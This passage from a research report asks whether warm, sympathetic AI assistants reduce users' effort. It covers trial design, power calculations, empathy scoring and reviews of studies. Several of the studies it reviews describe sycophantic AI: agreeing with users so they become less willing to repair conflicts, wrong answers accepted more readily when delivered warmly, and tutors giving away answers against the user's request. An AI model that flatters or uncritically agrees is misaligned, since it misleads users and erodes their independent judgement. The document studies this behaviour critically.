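The studies' short length is a bigger problem. Apart from the WhatsApp trial, they lasted two hours at most, and people were often doing a task the experimenter had set, so they had little chance to ease off. A student who hears "we got this" from a robot while a camera is running will probably keep working, but at home, three weeks before the exam, the same student could close the laptop without anyone knowing.

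## How to measure whether warmth lowers effort

Suppose a university gives one group of students a warm AI tutor for the three weeks before a statistics resit and another group a neutral one, then counts the practice problems each student attempts. The effect of warmth on effort is:

effect of warmth = average effort with warm replies − average effort with neutral replies

Comparing a warm tutor with a neutral one only works if both give the same help and agree with students equally often. If students attempt 52 problems on average with the warm tutor and 55 with the neutral one, the effect is −3 problems, and a negative effect is displacement. If the standard deviation is 20 problems, the standardized effect is d = −0.15.

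### Effort with the assistant and without it

Researchers should calculate this for effort both while students have the tutor and after it is gone, because the two effects can be opposite. In the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, people skipped fewer problems than the comparison group while they had the AI, but more after it was removed. A warm tutor might likewise keep a student working during a session but make them less willing to start alone later.

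Researchers measure the second kind of effort by taking the tutor away from everyone and setting new problems. Because both groups lose a tutor, the comparison is fairer than one between people who lose an AI and people who never had one. Losing a friendly tutor may still annoy students more than losing a curt one, so telling them in advance when the tutor will go would help.

Researchers also need to follow up some days later, because they can't tell on the same afternoon whether a student will go to see the teacher or apologise to a study partner. They should record the number of correct answers as well, since a student who spends ten minutes instead of twenty may simply understand regression better.

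### Separating warmth from answers and agreement

A factorial design varies two things at once and tests every combination. Here the tutor could be warm or neutral, and could give either hints or full answers:

| | Hint | Full answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Which test compares two averages?" | "Use a t-test. Here is the working." |
| Warm | "That's a frustrating one to miss. Which test compares two averages?" | "That's a frustrating one to miss. Use a t-test. Here is the working." |

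Comparing the rows gives the effect of warmth, and comparing the columns gives the effect of full answers. The design can also show whether warmth matters more when the tutor does the work, which statisticians call an interaction:

interaction = effect of warmth with full answers − effect of warmth with hints

For a quarrel, researchers could vary warmth and agreement independently, as Cheng and colleagues did with imagined disputes. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) used a similar design, with a chatbot that either adapted its stance to the user's or stayed balanced, and was either complimentary or neutral in manner. Its sample wording shows how hard it is to separate warmth from agreement. The complimentary, adapting chatbot tells someone worried about self-driving cars that the concern "shows that you are being a responsible consumer". This compliment also endorses the concern, so a chatbot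 meant to compliment people without taking their side couldn't easily use it.

It's safer to write the neutral reply first and then add warmth. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) came close to this with 199 people who answered six factual questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. The warm versions were rewrites of the neutral ones, with emojis, an opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly offer to explore the topic further. People could check the answers elsewhere, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

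People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often than with the neutral chatbot's. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots. Warmth therefore seems to have affected which answers people accepted without being a major influence on how much they checked. The study didn't fully separate warmth from content, because people could ask follow-up questions, which the two chatbots answered live under different instructions. The warmth was also enthusiasm about trivia, which is different from sympathy for someone who has failed a test.

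### Checking what participants noticed

Yazan and colleagues' manipulation check succeeded. Participants rated the warm chatbot's warmth at 5.66 on average and the neutral one's at 4.78, a difference of about d = 0.77. But participants found even the neutral chatbot fairly warm. Many trials probably have this problem and compare a very friendly assistant with a moderately friendly one.

A trial of warmth should also check that participants did not notice a difference in how much the warm and neutral tutors agreed with them. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a questionnaire with a separate score for "uncritical agreement". In one test, people scored chatbots designed to be sycophantic much higher overall than less sycophantic ones (d = 2.32). They also saw more uncritical agreement from the less sycophantic chatbots in personal conversations than in moral ones (3.04 against 2.39).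 People may read some agreement into any conversation about their own lives, so researchers should compare the two tutors' uncritical agreement scores instead of expecting both to be low.

These questions should come after the measures of effort, since asking students how warm their tutor was could reveal the purpose of the trial.

Excluding participants for low effort can bias a study that measures effort. Yazan and colleagues removed people who copied the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes, on the grounds that they had made no meaningful effort. Such exclusions are common in online research, but if a warm chatbot leads more people to make little effort, removing those who made the least hides part of the effect. Researchers can avoid this by excluding people only for things they did before they saw any replies, such as failing a pretest.

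### Counting behaviour

Each measure of effort can mislead in its own way, so a trial should use at least two.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Problems skipped | Giving up | A careless guess counts as an attempt |
| Time on task | Persistence | Attention can fall while time stays the same |
| Pages opened to check an answer | Independent judgement | People may check on another device |
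| Messages sent to a real person | Contact, or repair of a conflict | An angry message counts as much as an apology |
| Steps recorded by a phone or watch | Exercise | The device misses cycling and swimming |

Cheng and colleagues had people in the imagined disputes write a message to the other person, mainly to draw them into the story. A trial with real conflicts could help each participant draft a message and count how many send it.

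Ratings of satisfaction or felt support can't replace these measures, because people often like replies that make them do less. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study rated the agreeing AI's replies as better, even though it had made them less willing to repair the conflict. Words such as "objective" and "fair" were used about equally often to describe the agreeing and disagreeing AIs, so asking users whether an assistant was balanced would not have revealed the problem.

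Feeling supported also doesn't show that someone is doing better outside the conversation. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic assistant, and felt better after talking to it than others did after talking to the neutral one. But they became no more intellectually humble (willing to accept that they might be wrong) and felt no better understood by other people. Researchers can still use ratings of support to check whether participants noticed the warmth.

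### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the trial will detect it four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no effect. The number of people needed follows from these two choices:

1. With n people in each group, chance alone makes the difference between the group averages vary by about √(2/n) standard deviations. This is the standard error.
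2. A result counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero.
3. For four trials in five to pass that threshold, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.8 in total.
4. So d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which rearranges to n = 15.7 / d².

Halving the effect size quadruples the number of people a study needs. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes twice as many people per cell (one cell is one combination, such as warm with hints), because an interaction compares two differences, each with its own random error.

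| True effect (d) | Simple comparison, people per group | Interaction, people per cell | Interaction, total in four cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 126 | 504 |
| 0.20 | 392 | 784 | 3,136 |
| 0.18 | 484 | 968 | 3,872 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

The effect size of 0.18 comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that after talking to a sycophantic AI, people expected to need more effort to be understood by someone close to them. It's a reasonable guess at the effect to look for, though the study varied how much the AI agreed with people rather than how warm it was. A study with about 296 people per group, like theirs, will detect a true effect of 0.18 only about 59% of the time. The result could well be right, but significant results from studies with modest power tend to overestimate the effect.

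Cheng and colleagues aimed for 800 people in their live-chat experiment and stated that this would detect effects of d = 0.1 or more. By the formula above, two groups of 400 can reliably detect effects of about 0.2 or more. Adjusting statistically for people's traits would have lowered this threshold somewhat, but probably not to 0.1.

Detecting a small interaction takes a large trial. Suppose warmth lowers effort by 0.18 when the tutor gives full answers and has no effect when it gives hints. Detecting that difference takes 3,872 people, as does detecting the average effect of warmth over the whole trial, which is only 0.09. The same arithmetic applies to claims that warmth affects some groups, such as anxious students or people with few friends, more than others. Most trials are much too small to test these claims, so a subgroup result from a trial of 200 people is weak evidence either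 way.

Researchers can recruit fewer students if they measure each student's effort before the trial and adjust for it. If that measurement correlates at r with effort during the trial, the adjustment multiplies the required number by (1 − r²). With r = 0.6, the requirement falls from 484 students per group to about 310.

Another option is to have each person use both tutors in different weeks. If a person's effort in the two weeks correlates at 0.5, detecting d = 0.18 takes about 242 people in total instead of 968. The WhatsApp coaching trial by Li and colleagues used this kind of design but analyzed only 13 people. A drawback of this design here is that a warm week could still affect a student's confidence or habits during the neutral week that follows.

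### Showing that warmth makes no meaningful difference

A non-significant result can't show that warmth is harmless, but an equivalence test can support that conclusion. Researchers carry it out as follows:

1. Before the trial, they choose the smallest effect that would matter, such as d = 0.2 in either direction.
2. After the trial, they calculate a 90% confidence interval, a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.
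3. If the whole interval lies between −0.2 and 0.2, they conclude that any effect is too small to matter.

The interval is 90% instead of the usual 95% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error. One tests whether the effect is above −0.2, and the other whether it is below 0.2.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, for example, time spent with other people differed by d = −0.03 between the sycophantic and neutral assistants, with a 90% interval of about −0.16 to 0.10. This result would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 0.2 but fail one with a limit of 0.1.

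In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, the difference in skipping was d = 0.10, with a 90% interval of about −0.04 to 0.24. This difference is neither significantly different from zero nor equivalent to zero at a limit of 0.2, so the result is inconclusive.

If warmth has no effect, a trial needs about 428 people per group for an 80% chance of passing with a limit of 0.2, and about 1,713 with a limit of 0.1. Researchers who only want to rule out a fall in effort can run one of the two tests, with about 309 people per group for a limit of 0.2.

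Researchers who choose the limit after seeing the results can make almost any result pass. The limit is easier to judge in concrete units. In the resit example, where the standard deviation was 20 problems, d = 0.2 is four practice problems over three weeks. A statistics lecturer could probably say whether doing four fewer problems would affect a student's chance of passing.

### Scoring warmth in text

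Researchers also need to check how warm the replies themselves are, especially when an AI writes thousands of them during a trial. A common scheme is EPITOME, which Ashish Sharma and colleagues published in 2020 for text-based mental health support. It scores three parts of a reply from 0 to 2:

- Emotional Reactions express feeling for the person, such as "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result."
- Interpretations show an understanding of what the person is going through, such as "You must be dreading the resit."
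- Explorations ask about things the person hasn't mentioned, such as "Is something else making this term hard?"

Emotional Reactions come closest to warmth as defined here. A good question can itself be useful help, so a trial designed to hold help equal should keep Explorations the same in both versions.

Software can assign these scores cheaply, but a higher score doesn't guarantee that readers will notice more warmth. Jisun tested this in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (August 2026) by changing models' internal activity. Jisun calculated the average difference between a model's activity on exchanges with high and low scores for emotional reaction, then added that difference while the model replied to 50 prompts. This raised the automated score by 0.29 on the 0–2 scale in the Qwen model, about a quarter of the natural gap between its replies to emotional and neutral prompts. The score rose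 by 0.11 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma.

Six volunteers then compared some of the original and altered Qwen replies and showed no consistent preference. They had also chosen the intended reply only 23 times out of 42 on the test pairs that Jisun wrote to check whether they could judge warmth. The panel was therefore too unreliable to show whether readers would notice the change. The automated result is also partly circular, because Jisun built the adjustment from the same kind of labels that trained the scoring software.

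The software was worse at scoring Interpretations. It gave none of the 617 test items the middle score, and it couldn't reliably distinguish between paired replies that were equally warm but showed different levels of understanding of the person. Researchers who relied on it in a trial could easily conclude that two tutors were equally understanding when they weren't.

The people in the conversation are a better source, and automated scores only partly match their views. In *SENSE-7*, 109 office and other information workers rated an AI's empathy during their own conversations. An AI classifier predicted the right one of five rating levels 49% of the time, and its predictions correlated with the workers' ratings at 0.37. Automated scoring is useful for catching a supposedly neutral tutor that keeps apologising, but participants' own ratings should decide whether the manipulation worked.

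### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

Researchers can also look for signs of lost independence in ordinary use, without running a trial. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Its lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper defines disempowerment as having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgements that aren't truly one's own, or acting against one's values. An AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a second model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for their potential to cause each problem.

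| What the conversation might distort | What a severe case looks like | How often severe cases occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 |

These frequencies come from Anthropic's summary of the research, which reports mild cases in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations for each category. Problems were much more common on personal topics. The paper reports moderate or severe ratings in at least one category for about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% for software development.

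The third category is the most relevant to effort. It includes people who repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner or relative and appeared to send the messages unchanged. Some later told Claude they regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the category leaves out much of what this report means by displacement. Sharma and colleagues don't count losing a skill as disempowering unless the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so a student who let Claude do all their statistics homework might not be counted.

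The ratings also describe what a conversation could lead to, not what happened afterwards. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual harm in far fewer conversations, 0.048% for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. They consider these figures probably a lower bound, because most people who regret sending a message won't return to tell the AI. But imperfect software can also overcount rare events. If it wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations as severe, those errors would account for more than half of a rate of 1 in 6,000. The software's ratings were within one level of human ratings over 95% of the time, but that check is too loose to rule out such errors.

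The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received more approval than average. Approval fell below average when people seemed to have acted on the AI's judgements or scripts, but stayed high when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. This is another reason not to measure effort by satisfaction, although users who rate conversations may not be typical.

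The study can't show whether warmth contributed to any of this. Severe cases were more common among people who were emotionally attached to Claude or in a vulnerable state, but they might have relied just as heavily on a colder assistant. Both the paper and Anthropic's summary call for randomised trials. An AI company could recruit enough people for one, since 1,570 consenting users per group would be a tiny share of its customers. The company would still have to contact them later to find out what they did offline.

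### Benchmarks of support for human agency

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests AI assistants, rather than their users, for six behaviours that should help people stay in control of their lives. GPT-4.1 generated 500 user messages for each behaviour, and OpenAI's o3 marked the replies of 25 AI models, deducting points for specific faults.

| Behaviour | Average score |
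|---|---|
| Going along with a user's unusual values | 42% |
| Correcting misinformation | 40% |
| Leaving important decisions to the user | 39% |
| Encouraging learning | 34% |
| Maintaining social boundaries | 33% |
| Asking clarifying questions | 24% |

Encouraging learning is the behaviour closest to our student's situation. In one test, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as they add variables, and wants guidance without a direct explanation. One model replied with questions and a small experiment to try, and scored 10 out of 10. Another explained the reason and scored 0. Most replies across the models gave the answer by the end, though the user had asked them not to. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on this behaviour with 62%, and GPT-5 scored 43%.

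The marking seems reasonable, though far from exact. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 of the replies, and o3 agreed with their average judgement more closely than individual people agreed with each other.

All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the newest assistants. Scores can also change sharply between versions. The Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, for example by declining to act as a user's girlfriend, but the Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. Each test contains only one message from an imaginary user, so it can't measure anything that develops over a long conversation.

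A high score doesn't show that people will try harder either. A student who gets guiding questions might work through them or close the window and ask a different AI. But researchers could use the marking scheme to score both tutors in the resit trial on how often they give away answers. If the warm tutor does so more often, the two tutors don't offer the same help, and the researchers should fix that before any students use them.

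## How an assistant should express emotion

Companies have to choose a tone for their assistants now, although nobody has yet run a trial large enough to show whether warmth lowers users' effort. Researchers have proposed several rules for choosing that tone, but most are based on what people say to each other or like to hear, and draw very little on what users do after the conversation.

### Comfort or practical help

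Optimal matching theory, from research on support between people, holds that the best kind of support depends on whether the person can change their situation. Someone whose father has died mostly needs comfort, while someone with a broken laptop mostly needs help fixing it. Wang and Juan (2026), in *Expecting Empathy*, take the theory to mean that when a person has a decision to make, sympathy should lead into the advice.

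Many problems have a part the person can change and a part they can't. Our student can't change the mark but can change how they prepare for the resit, so a matched reply would express sympathy about the mark and offer practical help with the resit.

It is hard for an assistant to judge whether a person's situation can change. A student who has just failed may believe that they can't learn statistics. An assistant that accepted this would comfort the student when they need help with conditional probability. The comfort might also strengthen the belief because, according to Weiner's theory, people take pity as a sign that a failure was outside their control.

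Wang and Juan examined how people strike this balance with strangers. They collected 28,239 posts from three Reddit forums on careers, business and personal finance, and the top-ranked reply to each. Software sorted the posts by phrases such as "should I" and "I'm overwhelmed". Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply's empathy from 0 to 3 and estimated how much of the reply was practical.

| What the post contained | Posts | Replies with no empathy | Brief empathy | More than brief | Practical share of the reply |
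|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision | 19,525 | 78% | 21% | 2% | 88% |
| A decision and distress | 3,442 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 83% |
| Distress | 5,272 | 61% | 31% | 8% | 77% |

Of the top replies to people facing a stressful decision, 92% had either no empathy or a short acknowledgement such as "that sounds tough". People who described only their distress got no more empathy than people facing a decision, which is hard to reconcile with optimal matching. This is probably because people go to these forums for advice about jobs and money. Empathy scores for replies to stressful decisions averaged 0.57 on the careers forum and 0.24 on the personal finance forum.

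These figures describe a human norm and can't show what works, because Wang and Juan didn't find out whether the person who posted felt better, made a decision or carried it out. Other readers chose the top reply by voting, and a reader with a similar problem gets nothing from sympathy addressed to somebody else. A friend answering the same message in private might reply quite differently.

Among replies to stressful decisions, those with more votes showed slightly less empathy (0.37 in the top quarter and 0.50 in the bottom), but this is a poor reason to make an assistant colder. Wang and Juan suggest that people who give weaker advice make up for it with sympathy. However, the correlation was only −0.075, so votes and empathy shared about 0.6% of their variation. When the researchers took the length of replies into account, those with more votes had slightly more empathy.

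Wang and Juan also cite earlier research in which people judged advice to be better when it followed an acknowledgement of their feelings. That supports offering one sentence of sympathy and then help, roughly as the warm reply to our student does. It doesn't show whether thinking advice is better makes people more likely to follow it.

### The right amount and the right kind

Juan, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Appropriateness of Empathy in AI*, turn the idea of a suitable amount of sympathy into a formula. They treat empathy as a signal with a cost, and score it on three features: emotional language, attention to the other person's point of view, and use of details the person has mentioned. "That situation sounds stressful" scores low on the last of these, while a reply that mentions the user's mother's surgery scores high. Scoring the user's message in the same way gives the "demand" for empathy,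 and scoring the reply gives the "supply":

appropriateness = 10 − |demand − α × supply|

The factor α is below 1 because people tend to rate a chatbot as less empathetic than a person who uses similar words. Suppose α is 0.8 and a message has a demand of 8. A reply with a supply of 10 gets the full score of 10, and a reply with a supply of 5 gets 6. If the demand is 4, the two scores swap, because too much empathy lowers the score as much as too little.

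The proposal is a short poster without results. It recommends that a chatbot express more sympathy than a person would, to make up for users' doubts, but the extra sympathy may itself make the chatbot seem fake. The comparison with costly signals is also weak. A friend who remembers your mother's surgery has shown that they were paying attention, whereas a chatbot can repeat the detail with almost no effort.

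Demand is also difficult to measure from a message. Someone in shock may write only "Dad died this morning", which contains no emotional language. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026), an AI companion estimated people's feelings from their accounts of everyday events. The correlation between its estimates and people's own ratings was 0.67 for how pleasant the feeling was, but only 0.24 for how worked up they were. Eight of the 19 participants described times when it had misjudged how strongly they felt. One said, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad". An assistant that used such estimates to decide how much sympathy to express would often show too much or too little.

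Sympathy can also be the wrong kind. Almajed and ALdayel (2025), in *Incongruent Positivity*, describe three ways in which a cheerful reply fails someone in distress:

- **Dismissive** replies treat the feeling as an overreaction, for example by telling someone overwhelmed by homework to stop overthinking.
- **Minimizing** replies shrink the problem. One example tells a burned-out student that everyone goes through this, and recommends water and a daily walk.
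- **Unrealistic** replies promise too much. Someone who has failed a test three times hears that with more self-belief "everything will magically work out".

The unrealistic reply could plausibly reduce effort, since a student who believes it has less reason to revise. But Almajed and ALdayel didn't measure effort. They took 745 Reddit posts, paired the highest-ranked human reply to each with one from an AI model, and had paid annotators label both. The AI was more prone to misplaced positivity, especially when people were grieving or anxious. The three categories are more useful than this comparison, because the model was Llama 3.2 1B, which is tiny by the standards of today's assistants, and its replies were compared with the ones the community liked best.

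### The case for a colder assistant

Some researchers think the usual amount of sympathy is already harmful, at least for the young. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, argue as follows:

1. Companies train assistants partly on people's ratings of replies, and the raters are adults.
2. Adults prefer a reply that validates a worry to one that questions it.
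3. Assistants therefore learn to mirror the user's feelings.
4. Adults can cope with this because they already know how to manage their emotions, but adolescents learn to do so by working through manageable stress.
5. An assistant that always soothes them takes away the practice.

This is a position paper with no new data, although its title reads like a finding. It offers no experimental evidence for the preference in step 2. Its main figure comes from a study of 666 people in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking (a correlation of −0.68). That study can't show that AI use caused the lower scores, and it concerns AI use in general, not empathy. Step 4 may also be too optimistic about adults, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments became less willing to apologise after an AI agreed with them.

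Jiao and colleagues propose "stoic" assistants, which would lose points in training for matching the user's emotion too closely:

reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3)

Similarity here means how closely the emotional tone of a reply matches that of the user's message, and the penalty applies only when it exceeds 0.3. "I'm sorry, that's a horrible result" would probably count as similar to a gloomy message because it is gloomy too, but "Everything will work out!" would not. The penalty could therefore push a model from sympathy towards the misplaced cheerfulness that Almajed and ALdayel warn about. It would also miss a sycophantic reply in a flat tone, such as "Dropping the course is the right decision."

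The paper's two written principles seem more useful, and an assistant could follow both while being kind. One is to help users tell feelings from facts. The other is to favour replies that help users solve problems for themselves, for example by asking what they have already tried.

The riskiest part of the proposal is that the assistant would chat warmly with calm users but switch to stoic mode when someone seemed highly distressed, dropping emotional adjectives and unconditional validation. Jiao and colleagues would rather trigger this mode too often than too rarely. They admit that such a model could miss acute distress and respond insensitively to trauma or self-harm, and they want a safety override for crises. But the override would depend on software detecting a crisis, and the companion study suggests that software estimates the strength of feelings poorly.

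OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with people in distress. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts so that ChatGPT would recognise distress more reliably, "respond with care", and guide people towards real-world support. By OpenAI's own measure, the update cut replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour by 65–80%. This doesn't show that a warm reply works better than a plain one that directs the person to the same support. Still, a person in crisis may stop reading a reply that seems indifferent, and that could do far more harm than an unnecessary comforting sentence.

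Concern about dependence extends beyond adolescents. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) counts an AI's effect as a harm if it impairs people's ability to regulate their own emotional life, even if they don't notice. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) suggests that over time users may become less able to tolerate disagreement or waiting for reassurance. Researchers could test this by giving people either a warm or a neutral assistant for some months, then comparing how they cope when a friend takes a day to answer.

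### From listening to acting

If comfort does no harm by itself but sometimes ends a conversation too early, an assistant could comfort first and then move on to what the person might do. Quan and colleagues' companion, PAIR, works this way. It asks about an event, acknowledges the feeling and then suggests something to do, in about ten turns. Nineteen adults aged 18 to 33 used it for two weeks and completed 1,093 sessions.

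On some evenings the companion asked whether people had tried its earlier suggestions, and the researchers sorted 44 of the answers.

| What people said | Answers |
|---|---|
| Tried it, with a good result | 24 |
| Did part of it or something similar, or had mixed results | 5 |
| Did something they already intended to do | 4 |
| Didn't try it | 8 |
| Couldn't remember | 3 |

So people often acted after being comforted. Many of these actions were small, such as taking a break from a screen or choosing an outfit for an interview. People also reported back to the same companion that had advised them, which might have led them to say they had followed the advice. No group used a companion that didn't offer comfort, so the study can't show whether comfort made people more or less likely to act.

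The mood ratings have a similar problem. When people started a session feeling bad (4 or below on a nine-point scale), their mood rose by 1.3 points on average, and when they started at 7 or above, it fell by 0.1. Some of this would happen without a companion, since very low and very high ratings tend to move back towards normal.

PAIR also partly tests optimal matching. It chose between four kinds of advice (changing the situation, shifting attention, rethinking the event, or calming the body), mainly according to how strong the feeling was and how much control the person had. Mood improved by similar amounts with all four, which could mean that PAIR always picked the right kind or that the choice made no difference. Choosing the advice at random in some sessions would help distinguish between these explanations.

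Participants noticed when they got the wrong kind of support. One sometimes only wanted to hear that it would be okay. Another wanted the companion to "push me a little", and a third said that "sometimes you just want something to listen to you". An assistant could ask which of these the person wants, but the answer might not match what would help most. For example, a student who is avoiding revision may well ask to be listened to.

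In the study, people's messages got about 4% shorter each day, or more than 40% over the two weeks, while their ratings of helpfulness rose slightly, from 4.94 to 5.14 out of 7. The paper includes little discussion of what this could mean for effort. Perhaps people had learned what the companion, PAIR, needed to know. One participant spent longer on the opening message to "use as few words as possible", which took more effort. Another shared less because the advice had become repetitive. But describing an experience in detail can be part of working it out, so shorter messages could also mean that people were leaving more of the thinking to PAIR.

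Other designs are meant to steer people towards each other. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, 17 young adults in the United States, aged 20 to 25 and with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression, planned how a chatbot should help in situations such as a quarrel or telling someone about a mental health problem. They wanted it to help them prepare for the conversation, find wording they could adapt, and see the other person's side. They also wanted it to do less as they improved. One participant thought it should stop replying if someone kept asking the same question.

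One young man said that a chatbot had told him he was wrong in an argument and should apologise. Another time, a chatbot's agreement had made him more confident about confronting someone. He seems to have taken the chatbot's judgement seriously both times, which makes an unjustified judgement risky. The study recommends that chatbots distinguish validating a user's emotions from endorsing their interpretation of events.

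These preferences are less spontaneous than they appear, because participants were designing for goals that the researchers had already set. In describing the quarrel, the researchers told participants that they were turning to the chatbot "not to take your side" but for help in steadying themselves. In describing a difficult disclosure, they also ruled out comfort as a substitute for the other person. Users given a free choice often pick something else, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when a sycophantic assistant was the most popular of three.

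### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI has changed its position on warmth in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) described the default style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October 2026 revision, organises the guidance around five values instead. Two of them, human agency and care, are closely related to this subject.

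Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves". By that standard, displacement is a failure if it leaves people less able to act. Care means paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work, all of which a model could do without expressing sympathy.

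The revision also removes most of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that it drops references to kindness and to loving humanity, and considers this a mistake because they are more than matters of style. The change could help sustain people's effort if it lets a model be brief with one person and gentle with another, but it could also lead models to adopt whatever tone users reward.

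The passages Mowshowitz quotes deal well with the student who is about to send the teacher a furious email. They say that a user might regret sending an angry email, and that the model can raise concerns like this and help the user reflect. But the model shouldn't treat its guess about what the user will decide as a decision already made. So it may ask whether the email will help, but the student still chooses whether to send it.

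Anthropic calls its guidance for Claude a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The January 2026 version is more explicit about relying on an AI. Under it, Claude should give emotional support to people who rely on it for that, while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude doesn't need to teach coding to someone who only wants working code. In the week of the exam, our student would probably not endorse having let Claude do all the practice problems.

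OpenAI's wording focuses on what people can do for themselves, while Anthropic's also covers the other people in their lives. Both leave the model to judge how much comfort is too much, and both describe aims rather than results. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec.

Commercial pressure works against some of these aims. A company earns more when people come back, and people were more willing to return to an AI that agreed with them. Jiao and colleagues concede that their stoic assistant could lose users to more flattering rivals. To limit the problem, OpenAI's revised Spec lets style follow people's preferences but keeps objectivity as a firmer default. A user can ask the model to argue for one side, but the model shouldn't assume they want this.

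The evidence favors an assistant that is frank but still warm over one that is colder overall. When Cheng and colleagues had people imagine disputes, friendliness seemed to help participants tolerate being told they were wrong. A company might therefore keep most of its users with such an assistant.

### One message in three situations

Suppose the student writes only "I can't face this today", and the assistant knows the context from earlier in the conversation. The best reply depends on what "this" refers to. The replies below are suggestions, and nobody has tested any of them as a whole.

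If the student's father died on Sunday, nothing will fix the main problem, so most of the reply should be comfort.

| Line of the reply | Evidence for it | What is only judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry about your dad." | Optimal matching favours comfort for a loss. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, people felt closer to an empathic listener and less lonely, though no less upset. | That a few words from an AI have a similar effect |
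| "You don't have to deal with everything today." | None of the experiments tested this. | That permission to rest does no harm if nothing urgent is waiting |
| "Is there one thing that can't wait, like telling the university?" | Quan and colleagues' participants felt understood when the companion asked about their situation before advising. | That a grieving person wants a practical question so soon |
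| "Who could be with you this evening?" | First-year students became less lonely after texting another student than after texting a chatbot. | That the question leads to a call. It may hurt someone who has nobody. |

The reply leaves out "time heals" and "he'd want you to be strong", which risk minimizing the loss. It also leaves out "I know how you feel", because the assistant doesn't know that. "I can't face this" could mean something more serious than a bad day. If anything else in the conversation suggests the student is thinking of suicide, the assistant should first ask about it directly and give details of a crisis service.

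Now suppose "this" is a statistics assignment due tomorrow, and the student has been stuck on one question for two hours. Here the student can change the situation, so the assistant can keep its sympathy short.

| Line of the reply | Evidence for it | What is only judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "Two hours on one question is maddening." | People judge advice to be better after an acknowledgement, according to research that Wang and Juan cite. | That it makes the student more willing to continue |
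| "Your hypotheses are right, so the mistake comes after that." | Wise feedback and Weiner's theory both favour giving a reason to expect success. | That this is enough encouragement. The assistant must also have read the working, or the line is flattery. |
| "Which test compares the averages of two groups?" | In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, people who had mainly asked for hints later skipped fewer problems than people who had asked for answers. | That the hints were the cause, since people chose how to use the AI |
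| "Try that step and send me what you get." | Users of the WhatsApp exercise coaches often credited accountability. | That one step is the right amount to ask of someone who wants to stop |

"We'll get this finished" would be about as friendly, but it doesn't make clear who will do the work. The reply also depends on the deadline being real. If it were two in the morning and the assignment were due in a week, going to bed would probably be better advice than another attempt.

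Finally, suppose the student snapped at their study partner yesterday and is about to see them in class. The assistant has heard only the student's account, so it can sympathize about the quarrel without judging who was at fault.

| Line of the reply | Evidence for it | What is only judgement |
|---|---|---|
| "It's horrible being on bad terms with a friend." | A friendlier style didn't change how people judged the imagined disputes in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. | That sympathy is equally harmless when the reply takes no side, which they didn't test |
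| "I've only heard your side, so I can't say who was right." | People were less willing to make amends after an AI agreed with them than after it disagreed. | That taking no side is better than saying gently that snapping was unfair |
| "What do you think it was like for them when you snapped?" | The agreeing AI rarely raised the other person's view. Participants in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* wanted help in seeing it. | That the question alone makes an apology more likely |
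| "If you want to apologise, how would you put it in your own words?" | Several of the same participants didn't want to send a chatbot's wording, and some Claude users regretted having done so. | That the student can find the words without a draft |
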